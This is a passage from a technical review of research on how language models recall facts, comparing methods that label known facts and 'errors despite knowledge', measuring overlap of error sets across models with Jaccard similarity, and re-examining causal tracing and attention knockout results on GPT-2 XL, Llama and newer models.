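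Each model answers every question six times, after seeing three worked examples. One answer is greedy, meaning that the model always takes its most likely next token. The other five are random samples at a temperature of 0.5, a setting that allows some variation but still favours likely tokens. Simhi and colleagues took this approach from a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues on fine-tuning models with new facts. If all six answers contain the correct one, they treat the question as known. If none does, they label it an error from ignorance. They set aside everything in between. *HACK* gives these shares:

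| Model | Questions | Six of six correct | One to five correct | None correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 66.0% | 3.4% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 30.8% | 4.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA | 67.1% | 3.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Natural Questions | 34.5% | 5.3% | 60.1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | TriviaQA | 64.6% | 3.6% | 31.8% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Natural Questions | 31.1% | 4.7% | 64.2% |

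The three models have similar totals, but they may not answer the same questions correctly. Few questions fall in the middle, so excluding them removes little data.

The model then receives the known questions again under an altered prompt, with one worked example instead of three. If it answers a question wrongly, that question counts as an error despite knowledge. Otherwise, it serves as a correct example. For instance, Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after the instruction "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate" was added.

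Simhi and colleagues tried five kinds of altered prompt. *Truthful* prompts tell the model to be accurate. *Persona* prompts are requests for help written in the voice of a character, such as a nervous student or a grandmother. The *Alice-Bob* prompt contains spelling mistakes and describes a hard test that Bob, a weaker student, only needs to pass. *Snowballing* prompts, which appear only in the 2024 paper, begin with three questions and wrong answers to them, such as "Helium" for the element with the symbol H. *Realistic* prompts, which *HACK* added, resemble ordinary requests to a chatbot. The table shows the lowest and highest rates among the three models, as a share of the questions each model can answer correctly.

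| Altered prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
| Truthful | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Persona | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Alice-Bob | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Snowballing | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

Misleading examples cause the most errors, but even an instruction to be truthful causes some. Part of the effect may come from dropping two of the worked examples rather than from the new wording. The method needs many questions because few of them produce errors despite knowledge. With truthful prompts, about 24,000 TriviaQA questions produced only 640 to 840 such errors per model.

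Automatically matching answers to the expected one can also label a correct answer as an error. When Simhi and colleagues read 40 supposed errors, they found one that was essentially correct. For a later part of *HACK*, which also covers versions of the models trained to follow instructions, they applied much stricter rules. They removed answers that contained a synonym of the right one or were spelled almost like it, along with some badly formatted responses. These rules discarded 10% to 45% of the supposed errors. Those figures overstate how many of the original labels were wrong, because the researchers accepted losing some real errors to be sure of the rest. Still, a researcher who reuses the method on a chat model should expect to do some cleaning.

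That later part adds a label for certainty, which Simhi and colleagues measure in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and how much the meaning varies across sampled answers. For each measure, they choose the cutoff that best limits both errors labeled certain and correct answers labeled uncertain. Between 9% and 43% of errors despite knowledge still counted as certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. The certainty label is therefore as specific to one model as the knowledge label is.

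### Do the labels reflect what the model knows?

A model might have a fact and still give six wrong answers. To check their labels, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which means adding a vector to a model's internal states while it generates an answer. They reasoned that the vector pushes the model towards correct answers in general but carries no information about specific subjects such as Greenland. If steering makes the model answer "polar bear", the fact was probably in the model already.

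They computed the vector from the model's own examples. They averaged the internal states at the end of correct answers, did the same for wrong answers, and took the difference:

new state = old state + α × (mean for correct answers − mean for wrong answers)

They set α, which controls the strength of the push, to 5. They applied the push to the outputs of the 48 attention heads, the parallel units within attention modules, whose states best separated correct from wrong answers. They made separate vectors for errors the model made despite knowing the answer and errors it made from ignorance, and tested each vector on questions that had not been used to make it.

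On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors the models made despite knowing the answer, and 5% to 7% of the errors they made from ignorance. The gap was widest for Gemma under realistic prompts (21.2% against 4.7%) and narrowest for Llama under the Alice-Bob prompt (13.4% against 7.5%). Between 95% and 99% of correct answers stayed correct, so the vector did little general damage.

Simhi and colleagues found a larger difference in an earlier check, reported in the 2024 paper. They put an instruction to be factual and precise before each prompt. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors models made despite knowing the answer, but at most 3.2% of the errors they made because they didn't know it.

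These results support the distinction between the two groups, but not every individual label. Steering failed to repair about four in five errors despite knowledge, even though the model had answered each of those questions correctly six times, so steering often fails when the answer is available. It may fail just as often on facts that the model knows but has never produced, which makes a low repair rate weak evidence of ignorance. The comparison also favours errors despite knowledge, because the model answers those questions correctly under another prompt, and almost any disturbance might bring the right answer back. Steering with a random vector of the same size would show how much of the effect depends on the vector's direction.

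A more basic problem is that neither check distinguishes memory from a shortcut. A model can give the same answer repeatedly because of a name, as the case of Serok Nuvrome shows. If a trivia question contains a similar cue, the model may get it right six times out of six, and Simhi and colleagues would count the answer as known. This matters little for a study of why models stop giving answers they can give, but a study of where facts are stored would also need PRISM's shortcut filters.

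### Does "known" depend on how the question is put?

Simhi and colleagues tested how stable their labels are by relabelling 1,000 TriviaQA questions under eight settings, which varied the number of answers, the temperature, the length limit and the worked examples. On average, any two settings gave the same label to 92% to 94% of the questions. Agreement fell to about 80% between prompts with worked examples and prompts without them, even though the questions and the model were the same.

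Changing the form of the question has a larger effect. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested 230 facts in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. They followed OLMo-3-7B through 105 saved stages of its training. If a model stored each fact once and used it for every format, it should be able to use a newly learned fact in any format that it had already mastered. They wrote this prediction as:

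E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other formats), E(t))

Here, E(f, t) is the stage at which the model first reliably gives fact f in format t. E(f, other formats) is the earliest stage at which it reliably gives that fact in any other format, and E(t) is the stage at which it can handle format t for at least a quarter of the facts. The prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 testable combinations, and for 50.3% in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

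A failure here means that the fact had not appeared in that format by the expected stage. It may have appeared later or never, so the figure does not measure how many labels in the finished model depend on format. But the final 7-billion-parameter model still depended on format. The particular pairing of fact and format explained 23% of the variation in how strongly it favoured the right answer, beyond what the fact and the format explained separately.

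How often a fact transfers between formats depends on the format in which the model learned it. When a model had learned a fact in a format where it produces the answer itself, the fact appeared on time in another format in 40% to 90% of cases. The range was 3% to 42% for formats where the model only recognises the answer, such as multiple choice. Both ranges exclude transfer to true-or-false statements, which the model mastered late and where the rates were higher. A "known" label from a multiple-choice test is therefore poor evidence that the model can complete a sentence with the same fact.

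For each combination of fact and format, Elhelo and colleagues also searched for a small set of attention heads and MLP units whose removal would lower accuracy on that combination and affect little else. When OLMo-2-7B was tested on countries' official languages, removing such a set lowered accuracy on its own format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%.

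This suggests that a result about sentence completion may not describe how the same model answers a question. The search favored sets that affect only one format, so it shows that such sets exist but not how much of the model's knowledge is stored this way. The experiment used only facts that the models handled well in every format, and results may differ for facts that they handle less well.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, avoid a single label by separating facts that a model has stored from facts that it can recall. They built a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested 13 models on it, with eight answers per question. A question's grade g is the share of its gradable answers that are correct. They then use two definitions:

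encoded: g > 0.5 on at least one of two prompts that reproduce the original Wikipedia context

known: g > 0.5 on all four questions about the fact

Two of the four questions ask for the fact in reverse. For example, a model might correctly answer where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. In the test for encoding, models are not allowed to write out intermediate reasoning, because doing so could let them work out an answer they had not stored.

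GPT-5 and Gemini 3, among the strongest models when Calderon and colleagues ran the test, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without intermediate reasoning. When models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts, but the encoded share may still be somewhat too high because a long passage of context can help a model guess.

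The difference between encoding and recall is particularly large for obscure facts. In the strongest models, the encoding rate was only a few percentage points higher for popular facts than for obscure ones, but the recall rate was often more than 25 points higher. Tests that rely on a direct question, such as those in WACK and *HACK*, may therefore attribute many errors on obscure facts to ignorance even though the model has stored those facts. The models in those papers are much smaller than GPT-5 and will have stored fewer facts, so the share of mislabelled questions could be quite different.

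All of these studies select or label facts by testing a particular model, but they set very different requirements:

| Method | What the model has to do for a fact to qualify |
|---|---|
| Known-fact filter | Give the correct answer to one prompt |
| PRISM, exact recall | Have the correct answer among its top three for at least five paraphrases, with no shortcut found and a popular subject |
| WACK and *HACK* | Give the correct answer to one question six times out of six |
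| Elhelo and colleagues | Give the first token of the correct answer a high average probability over ten paraphrases, separately for each format |
| Calderon and colleagues | Answer four questions correctly more than half the time each, including two in reverse |

The same fact can pass one of these tests and fail another. If GPT-2 XL only ever ranked "Singapore" second for Thomas Ong, the fact would qualify as exact recall in PRISM but fail the known-fact filter. A model that reliably answers "Singapore" might still fail Calderon and colleagues' test, which also requires it to name Ong when given a description that fits only him.

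The most relevant test for causal tracing on sentence completions is the model's response to those same completions, with the shortcut filters applied. A label from a question-answering test is a less reliable substitute, even when it comes from the same model. Re-creating the labels for a new model mostly takes computing time, because the templates, questions and invented names can be reused. Simhi and colleagues estimate that producing all the datasets and results in *HACK* takes two to four weeks on a single graphics processor.

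## How far do the datasets of different models overlap?

Building a new dataset for every model is worthwhile only if the datasets differ. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues compared the datasets they had built for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. The three models can answer mostly the same questions, but they make mostly different mistakes on those questions.

### Jaccard similarity and chance

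Simhi and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items that two sets share, divided by the number of items in either set:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard score, J, is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, another answers 50 correctly, and 40 questions are in both sets. The two sets together contain 70 different questions, so J is 40/70, or about 0.57.

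That sounds like a lot of agreement, but two large sets will overlap even if they are unrelated. Let p be the share of all questions in the first set and q the share in the second. If the sets are independent, they have a share pq in common, and p + q − pq of the questions are in at least one of them. The expected score is then:

J(chance) = pq / (p + q − pq)

In the example, this is 0.30/0.80, or about 0.38, so much of the 0.57 could be chance.

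J also cannot reach 1 when the sets differ in size. The exact-recall group in PRISM contains 191 facts for GPT-2 XL and 580 for Llama 2 7B. Even if all 191 were among the 580, J would be only 0.33. A low J can therefore result simply from one model recalling more facts than the other.

### Known questions

The table compares the scores in *HACK* with the scores expected by chance. The chance scores are calculated from the published percentages for Llama and Gemma, using the rates under the realistic prompts for errors. The *HACK* scores cover all pairs of the three models.

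| Set | Dataset | Reported J | J by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known questions | TriviaQA | about 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Known questions | Natural Questions | about 0.64 | 0.19 |
| Errors despite knowledge | TriviaQA | 0.09–0.16 | 0.02 |
| Errors despite knowledge | Natural Questions | 0.09–0.16 | 0.04 |

A researcher will usually want to know how many questions two models share. The number in either set equals the two set sizes added together, minus the shared items, which gives:

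shared items = J / (1 + J) × (size of A + size of B)

On TriviaQA, 15,829 questions are classed as known for Llama and 16,097 for Gemma, with an estimated overlap of about 14,400. On Natural Questions, the counts are 7,038 and 7,904, with an estimated overlap of about 5,800. These overlaps, and the other estimates in this section that build on them, were calculated for this report and do not appear in the papers. If the scores are about the same for every pair of models, all three must have more than 12,500 known questions in common on TriviaQA and more than 4,000 on Natural Questions.

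Gemma reliably answers about 91% of the TriviaQA questions that Llama reliably answers, and about 83% of those from Natural Questions. By chance, the figures would be 67% and 35%. If Llama's list were used on Gemma without testing, it would include about 1,400 questions from TriviaQA and 1,200 from Natural Questions that Gemma does not reliably answer. That error rate is tolerable for some purposes, and testing Gemma on the list would remove the errors.

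The two models disagree about as often on Natural Questions as on TriviaQA. Only one of them knows the answer to about 3,200 questions on TriviaQA, or 13% of the total, and about 3,300 on Natural Questions, or 14%. The score is lower on Natural Questions because the models know fewer of its answers, so nearly the same number of disagreements makes up a larger share of the questions that at least one model knows.

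Some of the disagreement may come from the labelling, since even a single model's labels change slightly with the settings. The comparison between models used the same settings, which should reduce this noise, but random sampling leaves some of it. The number of questions that both models recall from memory is probably below 14,400, because a model can get a "known" label by using a shortcut instead of recall.

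All three models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters and answer similar numbers of questions correctly. Overlap would probably be lower between models of very different sizes, if only because of the ceiling on J.

### Errors despite knowledge

For errors despite knowledge, Simhi and colleagues considered only questions that both models can answer correctly. The scores of 0.09 to 0.16 are roughly two to seven times the chance values. These chance values assume that a model errs as often on the shared questions as on all the questions it can answer correctly. If the shared questions are easier, the true chance values are lower.

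Some overlap is unsurprising because some questions have a plausible wrong answer. For example, Mistral correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but answered "Pacific Ocean" when prompted to be factual and precise. Another model could easily make the same mistake.

But the overlap is still too low for one model's errors to replace another's. Under realistic prompts on Natural Questions, Llama makes about 745 errors despite knowledge and Gemma about 560. If J is 0.12, near the middle of the reported range, they share at most about 140. The true number is probably lower, because this estimate counts all of each model's errors, while J covers only questions that both models know. So at least three quarters of Gemma's list would be unsuitable for studying why Llama fails to give answers it knows, because those examples are not errors despite knowledge for Llama.

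Keeping only the 140 shared errors would solve that problem but leave little data, since Simhi and colleagues used up to 1,000 examples of each label to train and test their probes.

*HACK* probably misdescribes how its score was calculated. Simhi and colleagues write that they divided the shared errors by all the questions that are not errors from ignorance for the two models. That cannot be right for TriviaQA, where each pair of models has about 14,000 known questions in common and could share at most 978 errors under the four kinds of prompt in *HACK*. The score would then be at most 0.07, which is below the lowest they report. They also write in a footnote that each union contains at least a few hundred examples, which fits the number of errors but would be an odd way to describe 14,000 questions. They most likely divided by the number of questions on which at least one of the two models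 erred, as in the standard definition. The estimate of 140 shared errors depends on this reading.

In the 2024 paper, Simhi and colleagues give a wider range for the same three models, 0.1 to 0.36. That range includes the snowballing prompts, which produce far more errors than the others, and larger error sets overlap more by chance. The chance score under snowballing is between 0.07 and 0.13, depending on the dataset and the pair of models. The 0.36 probably comes from snowballing, where it would be about three to five times chance. Relative to chance, then, the models are no more alike under snowballing than under the milder prompts.

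### Errors also change with the prompt

A model's errors also vary with the prompt. Simhi and colleagues compared the errors that the same model made under two kinds of prompt, such as truthful and persona prompts, and found overlap scores between 0.29 and 0.47. Chance would give at most about 0.07. Seven variants of the realistic prompt produced similar scores, from about 0.3 to 0.5.

These scores are a fairer standard than a perfect 1 for comparing models. If a researcher collected one model's errors again with a different prompt, only about 45% to 64% of the new errors would also be in the first set, assuming the two sets were the same size. Changing the model lowers the Jaccard score further, to between 0.09 and 0.16. An error dataset is therefore specific to both the model and the prompt, and a researcher who reuses one has to keep the original prompt even when the model stays the same.

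Errors that a model makes with high certainty are more stable across prompts. On Natural Questions, Simhi and colleagues selected each model's high-probability errors despite knowledge and compared them across the realistic prompts. The average scores for six models were between 0.26 and 0.41, while random samples of errors of the same size scored only 0.05 to 0.14. When they measured certainty by how much the meaning varied across sampled answers, the certain errors still scored higher, but by a smaller margin (0.13 to 0.27, against 0.04 to 0.10). A researcher who needs errors that persist when the prompt changes should probably start with the certain ones. Each model was compared only with itself, so these results do not show whether two models are confidently wrong about the same questions.

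### Why other studies find that models err alike

The low overlap in *HACK* seems to conflict with evidence that language models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. The HuggingFace data covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The data from Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options.

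When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on HuggingFace and 60% on Helm. Random choices among the wrong options would match 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when their designs differed. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them.

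Agreement on wrong answers and overlap of error sets are different measures. Kim and colleagues' main measure is how often two models give the same answer to the questions they both got wrong. Jaccard similarity is the number of questions both models got wrong divided by the number that at least one got wrong, whatever they answered. Suppose two models each miss 100 questions and have only ten of these in common. If they give the same wrong answer to nine of the ten, their agreement is 90%, but the Jaccard similarity of their error sets is 10/190, or about 0.05. If two models miss exactly the same questions but never give the same wrong answer, their Jaccard similarity is 1 and their agreement is zero.

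An appendix to the paper makes it possible to estimate the overlap. Kim and colleagues also report how often two models agree on questions that at least one of them got wrong. If the models agree on such a question, they must both have given the same wrong answer. It follows that:

overlap of error sets = (agreement when either is wrong) / (agreement when both are wrong)

The table applies this to a typical pair of models from different companies. The first two rows come from Kim and colleagues' regressions, and the last two are calculated. They are rough because they combine averages over many pairs.

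| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both are wrong | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Agreement when either is wrong | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Estimated overlap of error sets (J) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| J by chance | 0.37 | 0.17 |

The two measures rank the leaderboards differently. Models agree more on their wrong answers on Helm, where questions have fewer answer options, but their error sets overlap more on HuggingFace, where they get more questions wrong.

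Even so, overlaps of 0.40 and 0.60 are much higher than the 0.09 to 0.16 in *HACK*, probably mainly because Kim and colleagues count every wrong answer, including those from models that do not know the fact. Simhi and colleagues remove those questions before comparing errors, and different models lack many of the same facts. The estimates for known questions imply that the sets of questions whose answers Llama and Gemma do *not* reliably know have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.67 on TriviaQA and 0.81 on Natural Questions. A dataset of facts that a model doesn't know would therefore transfer far better than a dataset of errors it makes despite knowing the answer. The format may also contribute, since a multiple-choice question offers every model the same few wrong answers, while the models in *HACK* write their own.

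Stronger models may have more errors in common than the models in *HACK*. For two models on Helm that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the same arithmetic gives an overlap of about 0.43, compared with 0.08 by chance. This overlap is further above chance than it is for average models, although the error sets are smaller. Still, of the questions that at least one of the two models gets wrong, more than half are errors for only one of them. These figures again include errors from ignorance, so they don't show whether errors despite knowledge also become more alike as models improve.

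A more recent test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), shows that models can often agree on wrong answers and still have few questions that they all fail. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though this figure overstates the agreement if it includes questions that only one model failed. Only 1.6% of the questions were failed by every model. Shared mistakes still lowered the accuracy of a majority vote of 15 models, which was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

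Models that all get a question wrong do not always choose the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found only 160 that every model got wrong. On those questions, the share of models that chose the most common wrong answer ranged from about 23%, the level expected from random choices, to 100%. A researcher whose dataset must include the wrong answers therefore has to collect them from each model, even for questions that both models get wrong.

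## Does the choice of examples change what interpretability methods find?

Different models need different examples, but this only matters for interpretability if the examples affect the results. Saynova and colleagues tested whether they do by running two standard methods separately on each PRISM group (recalled facts, shortcuts, guesses and ordinary text) instead of averaging across them. The results differed clearly between groups, and only the recalled facts clearly reproduced the best-known finding about where models recall facts.

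### The finding under test

Meng and colleagues concluded from a peak in their average causal traces that middle-layer MLPs recall facts at the last token of the subject's name. They proposed that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the last token of the prompt. The traces also peaked at the prompt's last token in the final layers, which is less surprising because the model computes its prediction there.

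The peak at the subject comes from a range of layers. Restoring the output of a single MLP had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues measured the MLPs' contribution by restoring their outputs in ten neighbouring layers at a time.

Geva and colleagues described recall in three steps. First, early MLPs enrich the state at the subject's last token with many attributes. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's state there corresponds to words such as "Marvel", "Ultron" and "armor". Information about the relation then moves to the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention in the upper layers extracts the attribute that matches the relation. They observed this extraction in about 70% of predictions. Geva and colleagues emphasized the lower MLPs and attention more than Meng and colleagues did, but they also found that the model gathers facts at the subject's last token.

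Both accounts rest mainly on averages over many prompts, and some individual traces look different. Meng and colleagues published a few of these exceptions, including two that look more like a shortcut and a guess than like recall. GPT-2 XL's answer about where Madame de Montesson died seemed to depend mainly on the word "Madame". Its low-confidence answer that somebody played the piano seemed to come from the word "performing" in the prompt.

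### Causal tracing on each group

Saynova and colleagues traced 1,000 prompts from each group in GPT-2 XL, using the original study's settings. Like Park and Jo, they expressed each effect as a share of the probability that the noise had removed. They also capped the result between −1 and 1 to limit the influence of prompts where the noise changed very little.

| Group | Middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token | Late layers at the prompt's last token |
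|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | Clear peak | Much smaller peak than for guesswork |
| Heuristics recall | No decisive effect | No decisive effect |
| Guesswork | No clear peak | Decisive |
| Generic language modelling | No critical role | Decisive |

These results support the original claim about recall. If the middle-layer MLPs retrieve stored facts, their effect should disappear when the model has no fact to retrieve, and in generic text it did. The subject's last token mattered somewhat more in heuristics recall than in generic text. Saynova and colleagues take this as a sign that the model uses some memorised information even for invented names.

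They also suggest that a strong effect at the prompt's last token may mean the model is not recalling a fact, but this probably does not hold for every kind of question. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) traced models answering questions with several correct answers and found that MLPs mattered both in early layers at the subject and in late layers at the last token, so late MLP activity can accompany recall.

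Confidence is a possible confounder. The results in the table come from the highest-probability predictions in each group. When Saynova and colleagues traced low-probability predictions instead, the prompt's last token had larger effects. Park and Jo also note that causal tracing tends to locate facts more sharply when a model predicts them with high confidence. Some of the contrast between recall and guesswork may therefore come from confidence alone. Comparing recall and guesswork predictions of equal probability would help separate the two explanations.

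### Why a mixed dataset gives the same peak

Saynova and colleagues then combined 330 exact-recall prompts, 340 heuristics prompts and 330 guesswork prompts. The average trace again peaked at the subject's last token, and a researcher who saw only this trace would conclude that the MLPs there are decisive. But 67% of the prompts came from groups that do not support that conclusion on their own.

This can happen because the average over a mixed dataset is a weighted sum:

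average effect = sum over groups of (share of prompts × average effect in that group)

When results are averaged across all prompts, a strong peak in one group remains visible unless effects in the other groups cancel it or produce a larger peak elsewhere. If a third of the prompts have a strong peak and the rest have no effect at that position, the averaged peak is a third as high but in the same place.

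Differences in confidence can strengthen this. Causal tracing originally measured effects in raw probability, so a prompt whose answer loses 50 percentage points can influence the average far more than one whose answer loses five. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this for three groups of equal size.

| | Probability lost to noise | Share regained at the subject | Share regained at the last token |
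|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 40% | 10% |
| Shortcuts | 0.05 | 10% | 20% |
| Guesses | 0.05 | 10% | 20% |
| Average of the shares | | 20% | 17% |

In raw probability, the average gain is 0.070 at the subject and 0.023 at the last token. The subject therefore appears about three times as important, although the last token matters more in two of the three groups. After normalisation, the subject's lead almost disappears.

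Saynova and colleagues found a milder version of this in the real data. Normalising the effects, which puts every prompt on the same scale, weakened the combined peak at the subject's last token but did not remove it. They suggest that recall prompts may dominate the mixture because the model predicts their answers with more confidence. Higher confidence cannot be the whole explanation, because the peak remains after normalisation.

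Comparing the raw and normalised traces is also an easy way to check a dataset, because it doesn't require sorting the prompts into groups first. If all the prompts involve the same process, the two traces should look similar. A clear difference suggests that the prompts involve different processes.

Saynova and colleagues caution that their experiment does not prove that the earlier results came from mixtures. Their combined set also differs from the 1,209 known facts, which were filtered to keep only correct answers. It includes invented people, for whom no answer is correct, and guesses that may be wrong. Even so, the mixture test shows that a peak in the average is poor evidence that most of the prompts involve recall.

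### Blocking attention

Saynova and colleagues also repeated the attention knockout experiment, which blocks the last token's access to other parts of the prompt. The table shows how much of the answer's probability GPT-2 XL lost in each group, with the original results for comparison.

| Prompts | Loss when blocking the subject | Loss when blocking the other words |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | 80% | about 15% |
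| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics recall | Little or none | 20% |
| Generic language modelling | 7% | 50% |
| Geva and colleagues, correct CounterFact prompts | up to 60% | 35–45% |

For recall, the paper gives the loss from blocking the other words as "15% to 45%". This most likely means 15%, compared with 45% in the earlier study, because the paper treats the result as disagreeing with that study.

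The conclusion that the last token receives critical information from the subject in the middle-to-upper layers still holds, and the effect is even stronger for exact recall. The conclusion that early information from the rest of the prompt is also critical holds for guesswork and generic text, but not for exact recall, where blocking that information does much less damage. This makes sense, because even without information about where Joseph Clay came from, a model can use the words "was originally from" to predict a place.

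Saynova and colleagues suggest that the earlier study averaged over recall and guesswork. The numbers roughly fit an equal mix of the two, which would give losses of 60% for the subject and about 33% for the other words. But other mixtures could produce similar figures, and the two studies used different prompts, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Averaging can also hide an effect, as in the heuristics group. Blocking the subject raised the probability of answers that came from prompt bias and slightly lowered the probability of those that came from name bias, so the average shows almost no effect. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of" with "Canada" because of the wording, so the name can only make that answer less likely. For "Hirashima Hideyoshi", it answers "Japan" because of the name. A researcher who studies shortcuts would also need to separate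 these two kinds of bias.

Saynova and colleagues used the logit lens to see where the answer emerges. This method converts an intermediate vector into token probabilities as if it were the model's final state. They counted how often the most probable token matched the model's eventual prediction. For exact recall, the match rates were higher than in the earlier study. For guesswork they were much lower, and the eventual answer was often present but ranked below the top three. Saynova and colleagues think late MLPs at the last token then raise the answer's probability using both the subject and the relation. For heuristics recall, those MLPs seem to produce the answer using little information from the subject's state.

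### Identifying the groups from their traces

If the groups involve different computations, it should be possible to identify a prompt's group from its causal trace. Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network to do this using the effects at the subject's first token, the subject's last token and the prompt's last token. They trained it on 3,000 prompts and tested it on 1,000 others, divided equally among the four groups.

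The classifier was right 72% of the time for GPT-2 XL, 78% for Llama 2 7B and 74% for Llama 2 13B, compared with 25% for random guessing. For GPT-2 XL, it correctly labelled 91% of the generic prompts but only 55% of the guesses. It also mislabelled 52 of the 250 recall prompts as heuristics recall. One in five of the prompts it labelled as recall belonged to another group, so it is not accurate enough to select recall prompts without further checks.

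The accuracy may also overstate how well traces reveal the underlying process. The groups differ in other ways, such as whether the subject exists and whether the text comes from Wikipedia, and the classifier could have learned those differences. The recall group also contains each fact in several wordings. If Saynova and colleagues divided the prompts at random, the classifier would have seen most test facts in another wording during training. Testing it only on facts absent from the training set would remove this overlap.

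Saynova and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model. A classifier trained on GPT-2 XL could not take traces from Llama 2 7B as input without conversion, because the models have different numbers of layers.

### Findings can transfer when examples do not

The Llama 2 traces led to essentially the same conclusions as the GPT-2 XL traces. In all three models, exact recall depended on the middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token, even though Saynova and colleagues selected the examples separately for each model. A finding can therefore hold across models even if each model needs its own examples to demonstrate it.

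The mixture test shows why a finding that transfers to another model is poor evidence that the examples transfer too. If someone runs GPT-2 XL's recall prompts on a newer model and finds the usual peak, that model could still be answering many of them by guessing or using shortcuts.

In the earliest replication, Meng and colleagues reused their GPT-2 XL prompts on GPT-J and GPT-NeoX and found similar traces. This is evidence of where recall happens in the larger models, but it doesn't show that all the reused prompts were good examples of recall. The traces also differed somewhat, with early attention at the subject's last token more prominent in the two larger models.

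Saynova and colleagues did not trace a Llama model on the recall prompts selected for GPT-2 XL. Comparing such a trace with one from prompts selected for Llama would directly measure how much borrowing prompts changes the result.

### Do newer models show the same pattern?

GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and the Llama 2 models from 2023, so the pattern may not hold in later models. Evidence from those models is mixed on the role of attention but fairly consistent on the importance of the subject and of early-to-middle layers.

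Choe and colleagues, who found unusually strong early attention in Qwen models, tested 17 models in total. In the four models they present in most detail, they disabled the MLP layers where the effect was most concentrated. This removed 70% of the effect in GPT-2 XL and 84% to 89% in the LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models, so MLPs mattered in all four, even where attention did too. DeepSeek models distilled from LLaMA resembled LLaMA, and those distilled from Qwen generally resembled Qwen, which suggests that distillation preserves much of the original model's way of recalling facts. But models in the same family sometimes differed, as GPT-2 Large showed strong early attention and the other GPT-2 models did not.

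Park and Jo found the same MLP site in all four of their models, and two further methods supported this result. One used gradients to estimate which states influenced the answer, and the other disabled the MLPs. Both pointed to the same early-to-middle layers.

A more detailed test suggests that recall is less localised than the average traces imply. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) selected 2,000 CounterFact prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and another 2,000 for Qwen3 8B. They first froze the subject's state at successively higher layers to find the earliest layer after which the model could answer correctly without processing the subject further. On average, this was about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen.

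They then looked for layers the model did not need. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they replaced the subject's states at some layers with states from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" and not "English", it did not need the correct information at those layers. They call the remaining layers a minimal path. About a third of the paths in Llama and 79% in Qwen skipped at least one layer. For more than 80% of prompts in both models, the search also found another path, usually through deeper layers. The model can use these alternative paths under intervention, but it may not use them in a normal run.

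Hochman and colleagues conclude that thinking of facts as stored in specific MLP layers is simplistic. Their results still fit the broader claim that the subject's state contains the answer by the early-to-middle layers, and the earlier observation that restoring one MLP has almost no effect.

The choice of facts may also affect these paths. In some cases, broad relations such as a place's continent needed fewer layers than more specific ones such as an organisation's headquarters, although the order varied between models. In about 15% of paths, correct information had to leave the subject's position at the first layer, before the model should have looked up the fact. Shortcuts could explain some of these cases, because the tokens in a name can suggest an answer without any lookup. The known-fact filter that Hochman and colleagues used would not remove such prompts, so repeating the search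 on PRISM's recall and heuristics groups would be a useful test.

Attention knockout has given similar results in other settings. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) applied the method to Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using standard attention. Blocking the subject in the later middle layers still caused a notable loss of probability. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) found that information from the subject and relation reached the last token in layers 10 to 20 for both English and non-English prompts.

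But *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that in LLaMA-3-8B the flow of information from the subject was just as strong for one class of wrong answers as for correct facts. Knockout results alone therefore cannot be used to identify examples of correct recall.

Results vary more in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many MLPs, called experts. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) tested whether particular experts were responsible for recovering a fact and found different results in the two models it studied.

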